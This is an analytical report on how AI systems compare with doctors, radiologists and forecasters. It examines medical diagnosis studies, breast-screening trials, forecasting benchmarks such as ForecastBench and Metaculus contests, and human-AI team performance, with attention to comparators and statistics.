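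The conferences already include a better specialist baseline. By tradition, an invited expert reads the case, reasons aloud and commits to a diagnosis before hearing the answer. Researchers could score those diagnoses on the same five-point scale. The expert has days to prepare, can consult anything and usually works in a relevant field, so this would be a far stronger comparator than a generalist with 12 minutes. However, the expert gets most of the findings at once, which is easier than having to ask for them one at a time.

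The simulated panel in MAI-DxO accounts for only a small part of its lead over doctors working alone, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to compare a sort of team with individuals. In 2025, o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel, and the most elaborate version of MAI-DxO added about seven points. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes much of the improvement in the *Science* paper to stronger underlying models as well. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

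### Two doctors and 76 emergency patients

A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used real patients' records and more senior doctors. Brodeur and colleagues published it in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a series of experiments, including one with patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They graded the diagnoses at three points, from the patient's first assessment (triage) to hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

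The figures come from a comparison of the AI with two experienced attending physicians on 76 visits, according to The Slop News. At triage, the AI named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for the two doctors. Once more information was available, the AI reached 82% and the doctors 70% and 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

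With 76 patients, each one counts for about 1.3 percentage points, so the AI was right about roughly nine more patients than the better doctor at triage and about two more at the later stage. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the AI and the doctor were equally good, because a sample this small can't rule out a gap of several points. But the claim that "AI outperforms doctors" has good support at triage and weak support at the later stage, even though the patients, the doctors and the AI were the same.

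The AI's lead was largest when the least information was available. That is useful in an emergency department, where staff have to make early decisions quickly. But the study scored diagnoses, and the main task at triage is to decide how urgently someone needs care. Another study, published by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, found that language models settled on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible, according to a summary by M3 Global Research, a company that surveys doctors. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models weren't ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

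Smithsonian Magazine reports that Adam Rodman, one of the Boston researchers, considered the main result to be that the AI works with the messy data of a real emergency department. That is a fair reading, and more careful than a claim about doctors in general. Both the AI and the doctors in the comparison worked only from written records, so the doctors couldn't use what they would have noticed by looking at the patient or talking to the family. The comparison also included only two doctors, a very small sample of the profession. If the hospital had recruited two others, the later result could easily have gone either way.

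The study's most striking result came from written cases about managing a patient's care rather than diagnosis, on which the AI scored 89% and doctors using conventional resources scored 34%. Critics object that Brodeur and colleagues took the doctors' scores from an earlier trial instead of recruiting doctors for the comparison. This is a weakness if the earlier doctors had different instructions or less reason to write full answers, though reusing old scores is common and saves a lot of money.

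The critics' objection to the marking is more serious. The rubric gave points for each appropriate step and took none away for unnecessary ones. If it lists ten steps, an AI that recommends 25, including those ten, gets full marks, while a doctor who writes down the five most urgent gets half. In a hospital, the AI's 15 extra suggestions could lead to needless scans, side effects and delays. A busy doctor also tends to leave out steps that seem too obvious to write down.

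However, length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the preprint of the study, GPT-4 scored about 42% on the same management cases, and it also writes long answers. If long answers were enough to reach nearly 90%, GPT-4 should have come much closer. The newer model was probably better at identifying the right steps, but the rubric can't show how much of the 55-point lead would remain if unnecessary steps lost marks. Re-marking a sample of the answers, with a penalty for steps that would harm the patient or waste money, would help to settle this.

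### Who the doctors were in other tests

Medical AI is usually compared with generalists working alone. A table accompanying a *Nature Medicine* comment on medical superintelligence lists the human comparators in trials from 2025 and 2026, and most of those trials used such doctors. This is practical because generalists are easier to recruit than specialists and each can attempt cases from every branch of medicine, while a fair test of specialists needs a different person for each branch.

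Google's research on NEJM cases gives an independent estimate of how much reference works help clinicians. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) asked 20 clinicians to list up to ten possible diagnoses for 302 cases. The clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis in about 34% of cases when they worked unaided and 44% when they used search engines and standard medical resources. Google's AI, working alone, reached 59%, so these resources closed about 40% of the gap. In Microsoft's test, references closed only about 23% of the gap, partly because Microsoft's AI was much further ahead.

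Some comparators are much vaguer. *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers* (Litwin and Parente, 2026) compared the 2024 model with people who answered NEJM's multiple-choice case challenges on the journal's website. The model got about half of the 20 cases right, while the readers' accuracy ranged from 9% to 63% depending on the case. The model's lead was statistically significant, but its size was uncertain.

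Readers of a medical journal's website may include specialists, students and retired doctors. Some will have thought hard about the case, and others will have guessed to see the answer. We therefore learn little from the result about how the AI compares with a practising doctor, and Litwin and Parente call for more research that uses licensed physicians. Researchers could also use the same poll to compare the AI with a crowd, by scoring the most popular answer to each case. If a case has five options and 40% of readers choose the right one, most readers are wrong, but the most popular answer may well be correct.

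### What doctors gain by combining their diagnoses

Unlike a vote on a yes-or-no question, a vote on a diagnosis can be right even when most of the doctors are wrong, because there are hundreds of possible wrong answers and the mistakes may be scattered among them. Suppose three of 14 doctors name the right disease and the other 11 each name a different wrong one. The right diagnosis wins with 21% of the vote. It loses if four or more of the 11 make the same mistake, which is likely when a rare disease closely resembles a common one.

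Microsoft's 2025 test nearly provided this comparison. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, about 14 per case, so Nori and colleagues could have combined the diagnoses for each case. They reported only how the doctors did as individuals.

The best-known evidence on pooled diagnosis is older and involves easier cases. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett et al., 2019) used 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve cases independently. Each person submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked answers, and counted a result as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

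Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine whose members never spoke to one another were right 85.6% of the time. Most of the participants were still in training. Pairs of non-specialists were right about 78% of the time, compared with about 66% for individual specialists working on cases in their own field. This suggests that a second opinion from another generalist can be more useful than a specialist's opinion alone, at least for cases of ordinary difficulty.

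These figures allow a rough guess at how pooled doctors would have done against Microsoft's system. Groups of nine made about 62% fewer errors than individuals. If pooling nine doctors with reference works cut errors on the NEJM cases by the same proportion, the group would score about 75%, eight points behind the AI. On the emergency cases, the group would score about 80%, level with the AI.

The estimate for the NEJM cases is probably too generous to the doctors. Combining nine doctors' answers won't produce a disease that none of them has heard of, and Barnett and colleagues gave credit if any of three guesses was right, while Microsoft's test accepted only one guess. The emergency cases are more like those Barnett and colleagues used, so a group of generalists could quite possibly match the AI on ordinary emergency patients, but nobody has tested this yet. Nine doctors per patient would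 cost far more than the AI, but a hospital could afford two or three for a difficult case.

### One reader, two readers and a consensus

Testers have compared AI with doctors' pooled judgments most carefully in breast cancer screening, because many countries already pool judgments there. In Britain and much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If they disagree, a third reader or a discussion settles whether to call the woman back for more tests. In the US, one radiologist usually decides.

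An invented example shows how the number of readers changes the standard. Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 60 have cancer. One reader finds 48 of the cancers and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women, or about 500. If two independent readers look at every image and the clinic calls back anyone flagged by either, they find about 58 cancers but raise about 970 false alarms. If it calls back only women flagged by both, there are about 25 false alarms, but the pair finds only about 38 cancers. A consensus discussion is meant to keep the extra cancers and discard most of the extra false alarms. Real readers tend to miss the same hard-to-see tumours, so the gain from a second reader is smaller in practice.

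*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared a Google system with the first reader, the second reader and the consensus on British data. The AI's false-alarm rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the first reader's, and it missed 2.7 percentage points fewer of the cancers. Against the second reader and the consensus, the study showed only that the AI was no worse, within a margin of five percentage points, which is larger than its lead over the first reader on either measure. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI outperformed the first reader in Britain, but it did not establish that the AI outperformed the consensus system that British women relied on.

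That study used old images, but *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) tested a different AI during routine screening of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed every mammogram, and a consensus discussion followed if any of them flagged it. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

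| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

The AI alone performed about as well as a pair of radiologists, which is a much stronger result than beating one. But the AI missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, and the radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged. A hospital that replaced both radiologists with the AI would therefore find nearly as many cancers as before, though some would be in different women. All of these figures also depend on human judgment, because radiologists made the final decision about every flagged image.

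The largest recent trial, Sweden's MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or screening in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read the image and marked suspicious areas for them. Because these radiologists used the AI, the trial doesn't compare AI with radiologists directly. According to the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening had missed many of these cancers. The trial could show only that the AI-supported method was no worse, but it used the full two-reader system as the comparator and measured an outcome that matters to patients.

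### How AI compares with each group of doctors

AI now clearly outperforms a generalist working alone on a written case, with or without reference works. The evidence comparing AI with the best individual doctors is good for NEJM cases and thin elsewhere. The table's only direct evidence comparing AI with doctors' pooled judgments comes from breast screening, where AI performs about as well.

| Test | Typical doctor | Best individual | Pooled doctors |
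|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases without references, 2025 (Nori and colleagues) | AI far ahead | AI far ahead | |
| NEJM cases with references, 2026 (EconoTimes) | AI ahead | | |
| Emergency cases, 2026 (EconoTimes) | AI ahead | | |
| Emergency patients at triage (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI ahead | AI ahead of the better of two | |
| The same patients with more information (Brodeur and colleagues) | No clear difference | No clear difference | |
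| Breast screening, British data (McKinney and colleagues) | AI ahead of the first reader | | AI no worse than the consensus |
| Breast screening, Stockholm (Dembrower and colleagues) | | | AI about level with two radiologists |

Microsoft's next study will test MAI-DxO on patients instead of written cases, but it won't fill the gap in the last column. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel will talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently. The Express Tribune adds that the researchers will test how well MAI-DxO sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms. If at least two doctors assess each patient, the researchers could also score the doctors' combined judgement with little extra work.

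## Forecasting: one forecaster, a crowd or a market

Forecasting tests need no expert to write the answer key, because events show which forecasts were right. They also pool people's answers and score the result, which most tests in law and medicine did not do. Some also compare AI with a market price. A claim that AI out-forecasts experts can therefore refer to a comparison with one professional, with dozens of them combined or with a market, and in 2026 these comparisons gave different results.

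### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance:

- If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating one's confidence makes the average score worse. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.20.

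The best possible average score is 0.16 on events like that one, but about 0.01 on events that are 99% likely. Comparing two forecasters' raw scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions or equally hard ones.

### ForecastBench's questions and panels

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes its design. Software generates half of the questions from public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The other half, called market questions, come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count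 equally toward a system's overall score.

The human scores in ForecastBench come from a panel of the public and a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. For each panel, ForecastBench takes the median forecast on each question and scores the whole series as if one person had made it. The "superforecaster median" is therefore the score of an aggregated crowd, not the score of the median superforecaster, and it will usually be better than most of the panel members' own scores.

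The AI systems keep getting new questions while the humans' answers stay the same, so ForecastBench has to adjust for question difficulty. On market questions, it takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the humans average 0.08 on questions where the market averaged 0.10, and an AI averages 0.06 on easier ones where the market averaged 0.07. The AI has the better raw score, but the humans rank higher because they beat the market by 0.02 and the AI beat it by only 0.01.

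For questions generated from data, which have no market price, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's accuracy and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. An older AI model links the humans to a newer model if it answered some of the same questions as each of them. GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so its ranking against them depended entirely on such links.

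### From 22nd place to "likely parity"

In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd. The superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Their error was 68% lower than that of always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

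The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI entry, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. To estimate how much luck might have affected the comparison, the institute used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the real set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores.

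The one-sided p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

So the institute could not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. The human sample is also small, especially for market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved, compared with 521 data questions. Because the two kinds of question count equally overall, each market question has about nine times the weight of a data question. The Forecasting Research Institute cautiously described its results as more consistent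 with parity than with AI being better.

In May, AI matched the superforecasters on the data questions. These suit AI because answering them depends on looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. In July, the institute announced that Cassi's system had become the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on those as well.

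### Objections to a panel from 2024

*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026) objects that the institute compared people who had forecast once, two years earlier, with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The superforecasters were predicting events that hadn't happened yet, just as the AI systems were, so the age of their forecasts doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair. It would be unfair if superforecasters have improved since 2024, for example by using AI. The age also makes the adjustment for difficulty less reliable. On market questions, the benchmark compares the superforecasters' lead over 2024 prices with an AI's lead over more recent ones. This underrates the AI if markets have become more accurate, because the same lead is now harder to achieve, and overrates it if they have become less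 accurate. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would remove most of this uncertainty.

A new round may not satisfy Good Judgment, which also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and it cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. This is a good reason not to treat the 2024 panel's forecasts as the best that superforecasters can do. The company also says that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

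Another of Good Judgment's arguments is now out of date. In April 2026 it pointed out that superforecasters still led AI on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. This index converts the adjusted scores to a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores about 50. Dominus confirms the April figures but finds that an AI first took the lead on 29 June. By August the AI was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6.

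The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, but their lead over the market was the same on both dates. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, and that had risen by more than a third since the spring. The fall therefore doesn't mean that their forecasts turned out worse, and scores on this index are comparable only if they come from the same day.

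The panel is also arguably too strong a comparator. A single model has to match the pooled forecasts of 39 experts, which many of the 39 would probably fail to do on their own. If three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, the middle forecast scores 0.027 better than the three do on average, whether or not the event happens. That is more than the 0.02 by which GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters in October 2025, so GPT-4.5 may already have been about as good as a typical superforecaster. The institute could check this by ranking the 39 people individually. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also pools several forecasts. For a government that can afford a panel, the pooled forecast is still the right standard.

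### The market price as an opponent

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 36 cents, the price implies roughly a 36% chance of the event. ForecastBench uses "market" loosely, because its Metaculus figure is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

Collective forecasts are usually good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Someone who knows about such a bias can correct for it, so the market isn't epistemically efficient relative to that person.

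In ForecastBench's main ranking, AI systems can see the market price, and some models did little more than copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". A good score on these questions is therefore evidence of skill only if it is better than the score that the market price itself would get.

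| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they saw, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models were hardly better than always answering 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but copying it would have improved them more. These models use simple prompts and have no access to news, so they are much weaker than the best entries.

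Dominus tested each of 527 entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few entries would appear to beat the market by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's and uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

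Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, since the institute had chosen them as its benchmark before anyone knew their results. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading on many of the same questions. Testing the system on the results that put it in the lead will tend to overstate its skill. The two also differ by only about 0.005, far less than that difference's margin of error of roughly 0.024, so the market questions can't show which is better.

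The test is in one respect stricter than Dominus describes. Dominus presents it as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the scoring uses the price from ten days later, which is more accurate. An AI with web search could have looked up the newer price, so this is a fair standard for the strongest systems. In the published ranking, 34 of 273 entries scored above the newer price and 69 scored above the older one. Dominus didn't test how many of the 69 could have done so by luck.

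The superforecasters answered only a small set of market questions, which could have favored them. The average forecaster does best against the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions would make people look better. Dominus reweighted the results to check for this, and the superforecasters' lead over the market changed by less than 0.001.

The Financial Times ran a narrower test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right but gained little, because a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064 instead of zero. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight rate meetings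 a year, so a test like this has few questions.

### Live forecasts on both sides

Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and noted that its professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by July, but in September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a much closer season.

In the FutureEval contest, professional forecasters and bots forecast the same unresolved questions. Metaculus chooses the professionals, called Pros, for their records on the site and their ability to explain their reasoning. In Spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them and see one another's forecasts. The bots, built by hobbyists, companies and Metaculus, forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots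 using separate questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%, the bots lose 13 points if it happens and gain 41 if it doesn't. The bots' worst average so far is −20, which is what they would get if they gave the actual outcome 57% every time the Pros gave it 70%. In Summer 2026 their average was −0.26, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 69.8% against the Pros' 70%.

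| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the Summer figure, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. It is wider than the Spring interval, so the smaller gap in Summer isn't stronger evidence that the two sides are equal. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck, but the change from Spring to Summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784).

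Small differences will be hard to detect for years. In the Spring contest, the teams' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. If one side were truly better by one point per question, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. That is about 13 seasons the size of Spring's.

### Three headlines from one season

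Wilson also ranked the Pros and all 274 bots individually for Summer 2026. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The best bot came fifth, ahead of six of the ten Pros. One could truthfully report from this ranking that AI beats most professional forecasters or that the best humans still lead, and from the comparison between teams that there is no detectable difference.

The third comparison is the most reliable. The top scorers among 274 bots and ten Pros were probably lucky as well as good, but Metaculus avoided this problem by choosing both teams based on other results.

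The individual ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score, so a bot gives up points when it skips questions on which it would have scored well. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. But the bot Preseen-Chestnut, which answered only 71 of the 99 questions, averaged 23.2 points per question answered, a higher average than six of the Pros. Ranked by average, at most four Pros would have finished above every bot, the same number as in Summer. The total is still the more sensible measure, because an average over fewer questions depends more on luck and a forecaster could raise it by skipping hard ones.

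A third way to score the contest, counting the questions each side won, would have made the Pros clear winners. They did better than the bot team on 64% of the Spring questions, a split that would happen only about one time in a hundred if each side were equally likely to win a question. The average scores were close because the bots had larger margins on the questions they won. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small.

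The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. Pooling AI forecasts improved them only when Metaculus was selective about which ones to include. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros in Summer, about as badly as the ten best bots had done in 2024. In Spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

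### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate tournament in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people came first and second in Spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

AI did better in the Summer Cup, at least partway through. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August the bot laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now considers them close, but he compares the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a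 rigorous test.

That seems right, because finishing near the top over fifty questions takes luck as well as skill. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people in the Spring top ten were there again partway through Summer, and so were two of the bots. The current season runs until 1 January 2027.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) cited the Cup and ForecastBench for the claim that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance". "Equal" is a fair summary of the comparisons with pooled experts, but "beat" has much weaker support because the AI's lead on ForecastBench's market questions is well within the margin of error and a single Cup season is a small sample. In the FutureEval results published twelve days later, the Pros were very slightly ahead.

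De Neufville adds that the best human forecasters now use AI to help with some of their research and analysis, so human scores in live contests may partly reflect AI assistance.

### Who wins, by comparator

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as pooled groups of elite forecasters, but the evidence that they beat the market is weak.

| Comparator | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | AI ahead | Bastani and colleagues |
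| Typical professional | Best bot ahead | Wilson |
| Best individual professional | Professional ahead of every bot | Wilson |
| Ten professionals, pooled | No detectable difference from the ten best bots; far ahead of all 274 | Wilson |
| 39 superforecasters, pooled | No detectable difference from the best AI systems | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Market price | Most AI systems behind, none reliably ahead | Dominus |

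## Experts who may use AI themselves

Some of the forecasters who compete against bots already use AI for part of their research, but nearly all the experts in the other tests had to work without it. Letting experts use AI makes the comparison more realistic, but it also means that AI is being compared with people who use AI.

### What the team has to beat

If a doctor scores 70 alone and 80 with an AI, the AI has helped her. If the AI scores 90 alone, though, involving her has cost ten points. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, separate these two comparisons. With H for the person's score, A for the AI's and T for the team's:

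- Augmentation means that T > H.
- Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that T > max(H, A).

Harvey reports complementarity for lawyers using its contract-review tool, whereas the German legal problems in *BenGER* showed only augmentation.

Complementarity is hard to achieve when the AI is much better than the person. Suppose an expert gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63 questions, only the AI is right on 27, only the expert is right on 7, and neither is right on 3. The expert answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may change her own. If she always knew which answer to trust, she would score 97.

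The team beats the AI only if she corrects more of its wrong answers than she rejects right ones. She can correct at most seven errors, but she could reject up to 27 right answers. If she corrects six errors, she can reject no more than five right answers, so she has to accept the AI's answer on at least 22 of the 27 questions where it is right and she initially disagrees. If the AI got 98 right, she would have only one or two errors to correct.

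### Three trials with older models

Three randomised trials, all using models that are now far out of date, measured doctors without AI, doctors with AI and the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), run in late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis.

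The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had refined its prompt beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own, so that score partly reflects human help. It also comes from only three runs through the cases, so GPT-4's lead over the doctors working without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

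The same group tested decisions about managing a patient's care, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by chance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 46 doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, 46 without it averaged 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. GPT-4 clearly helped the doctors, but the trial couldn't show whether doctors with GPT-4 did better or worse than GPT-4 alone. They could have been anywhere from nine points worse to seven points better. The marking may also have favoured long answers, as it did in the Boston study.

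The result was between these two in the test on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases by McDuff and colleagues, who also let some clinicians use Google's AI, AMIE. These clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis 51.7% of the time, about halfway between the lists of clinicians who had only search tools and AMIE's own. With AMIE's help, clinicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Their first choice was right about as often with AMIE (25.2% of cases) as with search (24.3%).

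| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11% |
| Managing care (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 91% |
| Difficult diagnoses (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 | 50% |

The last column shows how much of the AI's lead the doctors made up by using it. No group closed the whole gap, though doctors could have done so by handing in the AI's answers unchanged. With the same model and similar doctors, the share ranged from 11% to 91%, so a result from one kind of task is a poor predictor of the result on another.

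### Why help from a better AI can fail

Of the 50 doctors in the diagnosis trial, 29 used language models less than once a month or had never used one. Doctors with more experience of these models seemed to gain more from GPT-4, about five points, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to write prompts might help. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, but notes that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

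Studies of other tasks provide better evidence that people ignore good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets covering skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, online reviews and other yes-or-no judgements. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

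At those rates, the expert in the invented example would adopt about nine of the AI's 27 right answers and correct between five and six of its errors. She would score about 78, eight points higher than she would alone and 12 points lower than the AI.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake of over-relying on the AI and accepting everything it suggests. An expert who does this scores 90 in the example, so over-relying on a better AI loses her fewer points than ignoring it. But she adds nothing to the AI's work, and her approval gives a false impression that someone has checked it.

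### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as an effect size, roughly the difference between two scores divided by the usual spread among participants. On average, teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two performed better alone.

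The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments in which an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People were 55% accurate on the hotel reviews, and the team reached 69%. On the birds, people were 81% accurate and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

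The better of two measured scores is often partly due to luck, so the test for complementarity is slightly too strict when the person and the AI perform about equally well. That can't explain a pattern this strong. More importantly, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the set-ups, so the average mostly describes how well people take advice, not every way of combining people and AI. Teams did better at creating content than at choosing among options, although the gain over the better member was too uncertain to establish complementarity.

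Most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 questions with no practice.

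When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the teams beat the better member by an estimated 0.3, though the margin of error included no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. The studies differed in other ways, and none randomly varied whether people got feedback, so feedback is promising but hasn't yet been shown to solve the problem. Many professionals also get slow or patchy feedback. For example, an emergency doctor may never hear how a patient's illness turned out.

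### Asking the person and the AI separately

In a hybrid confirmation tree, people never see the AI's advice, so they can't ignore it or defer to it. A person and an AI independently answer the same yes-or-no question. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two answers differ.

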